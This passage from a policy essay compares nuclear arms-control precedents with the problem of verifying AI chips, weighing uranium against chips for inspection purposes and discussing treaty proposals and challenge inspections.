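| Iraq, strikes in 1998 | Weakened by war and sanctions | More than 7 years of inspections | Disputed claim to enforce Council resolutions |
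| Iran, strikes in 2025 | No nuclear weapons | Probably under a week to produce uranium for one bomb | Used outside the treaty |

The countries that faced the harshest measures could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Disarmament and bombing came closest to physically stopping a programme, but neither came from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The record contains no example of force disarming a great power.

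Most of the successes also took years, while a government with a large stock of chips could finish a banned training run in days.

### Chips compared with enriched uranium

Baker argues that checking AI chips could become about as manageable as checking nuclear material. Both involve valuable secrets, equipment with legitimate uses, and companies as well as governments. States have accepted intrusive checks before. Nearly all disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and Washington and Moscow even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

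The physical differences make some checks easier and others harder:

| Feature | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Few enrichment plants | Few advanced factories |
| Permitted and forbidden use | Purity helps distinguish them: 4.5 per cent in fuel at Iran's Bushehr reactor, about 90 per cent for weapons | The same chip can serve customers or train a banned model |
| Traces at a hidden site | Inspectors may find particles after the material has gone | Removed chips leave no comparable trace |
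| Useful life | Far longer than any treaty | Usually a few years |
| Product | Each bomb needs more material | A trained model can be copied at almost no cost |

Chips have one clear advantage over uranium for enforcement, because hidden chips wear out while a hidden stock of uranium stays dangerous for as long as anyone keeps it. But better algorithms can make hidden chips more dangerous before they wear out.

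The last row matters more once a model exists. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium could survive the destruction of its enrichment plants, but each bomb would use up some of it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Copying it leaves the original intact, so seizure and force have to come before training finishes.

Chips are also much more important to the civilian economy than highly enriched uranium. An embargo on weapons-grade uranium affects few businesses, but one on AI chips would affect hospitals, banks and universities. Enforcement would also burden ordinary companies, which might lobby against it.

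Nuclear inspectors can also rely on measurements that experts on both sides accept. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful behaviour before it happens. The comparison with uranium so gives more support to treaties that rely on counting chips and computing power than to treaties that rely on judging whether a model is safe.

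Baker's optimism also depends on developers having affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments starting with a limited inspection system that they could expand quickly. All the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. The secure hardware for checking chips was still not ready in late 2026, so a limited system of registers and site visits is a more realistic start.

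### Agreeing to a power and using it

Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons agency OPCW, are more hopeful about these precedents. Their *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI.

The arms-control record supports the proposals' assumption that states can agree. Fear helps explain why they did. Finke connects the acceptance of IAEA inspections to the belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger, and cites President Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of leading to nuclear war. Baker expects governments to accept less for AI while they treat its dangers as a lower priority, though that could change.

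An agreed power may not work in practice. Nuclear inspections became much stronger only after Iraq had nearly built a bomb despite them, and there might be no chance to strengthen an AI agreement after a similar near miss. The challenge inspection is a precedent for a right of entry at short notice, but it doesn't show that governments will dare to use that right. Drafters could make the right easier to use by letting the inspectorate choose some sites itself and requiring a minimum number of short-notice visits each year, so that a visit would no longer amount to an accusation by another government.
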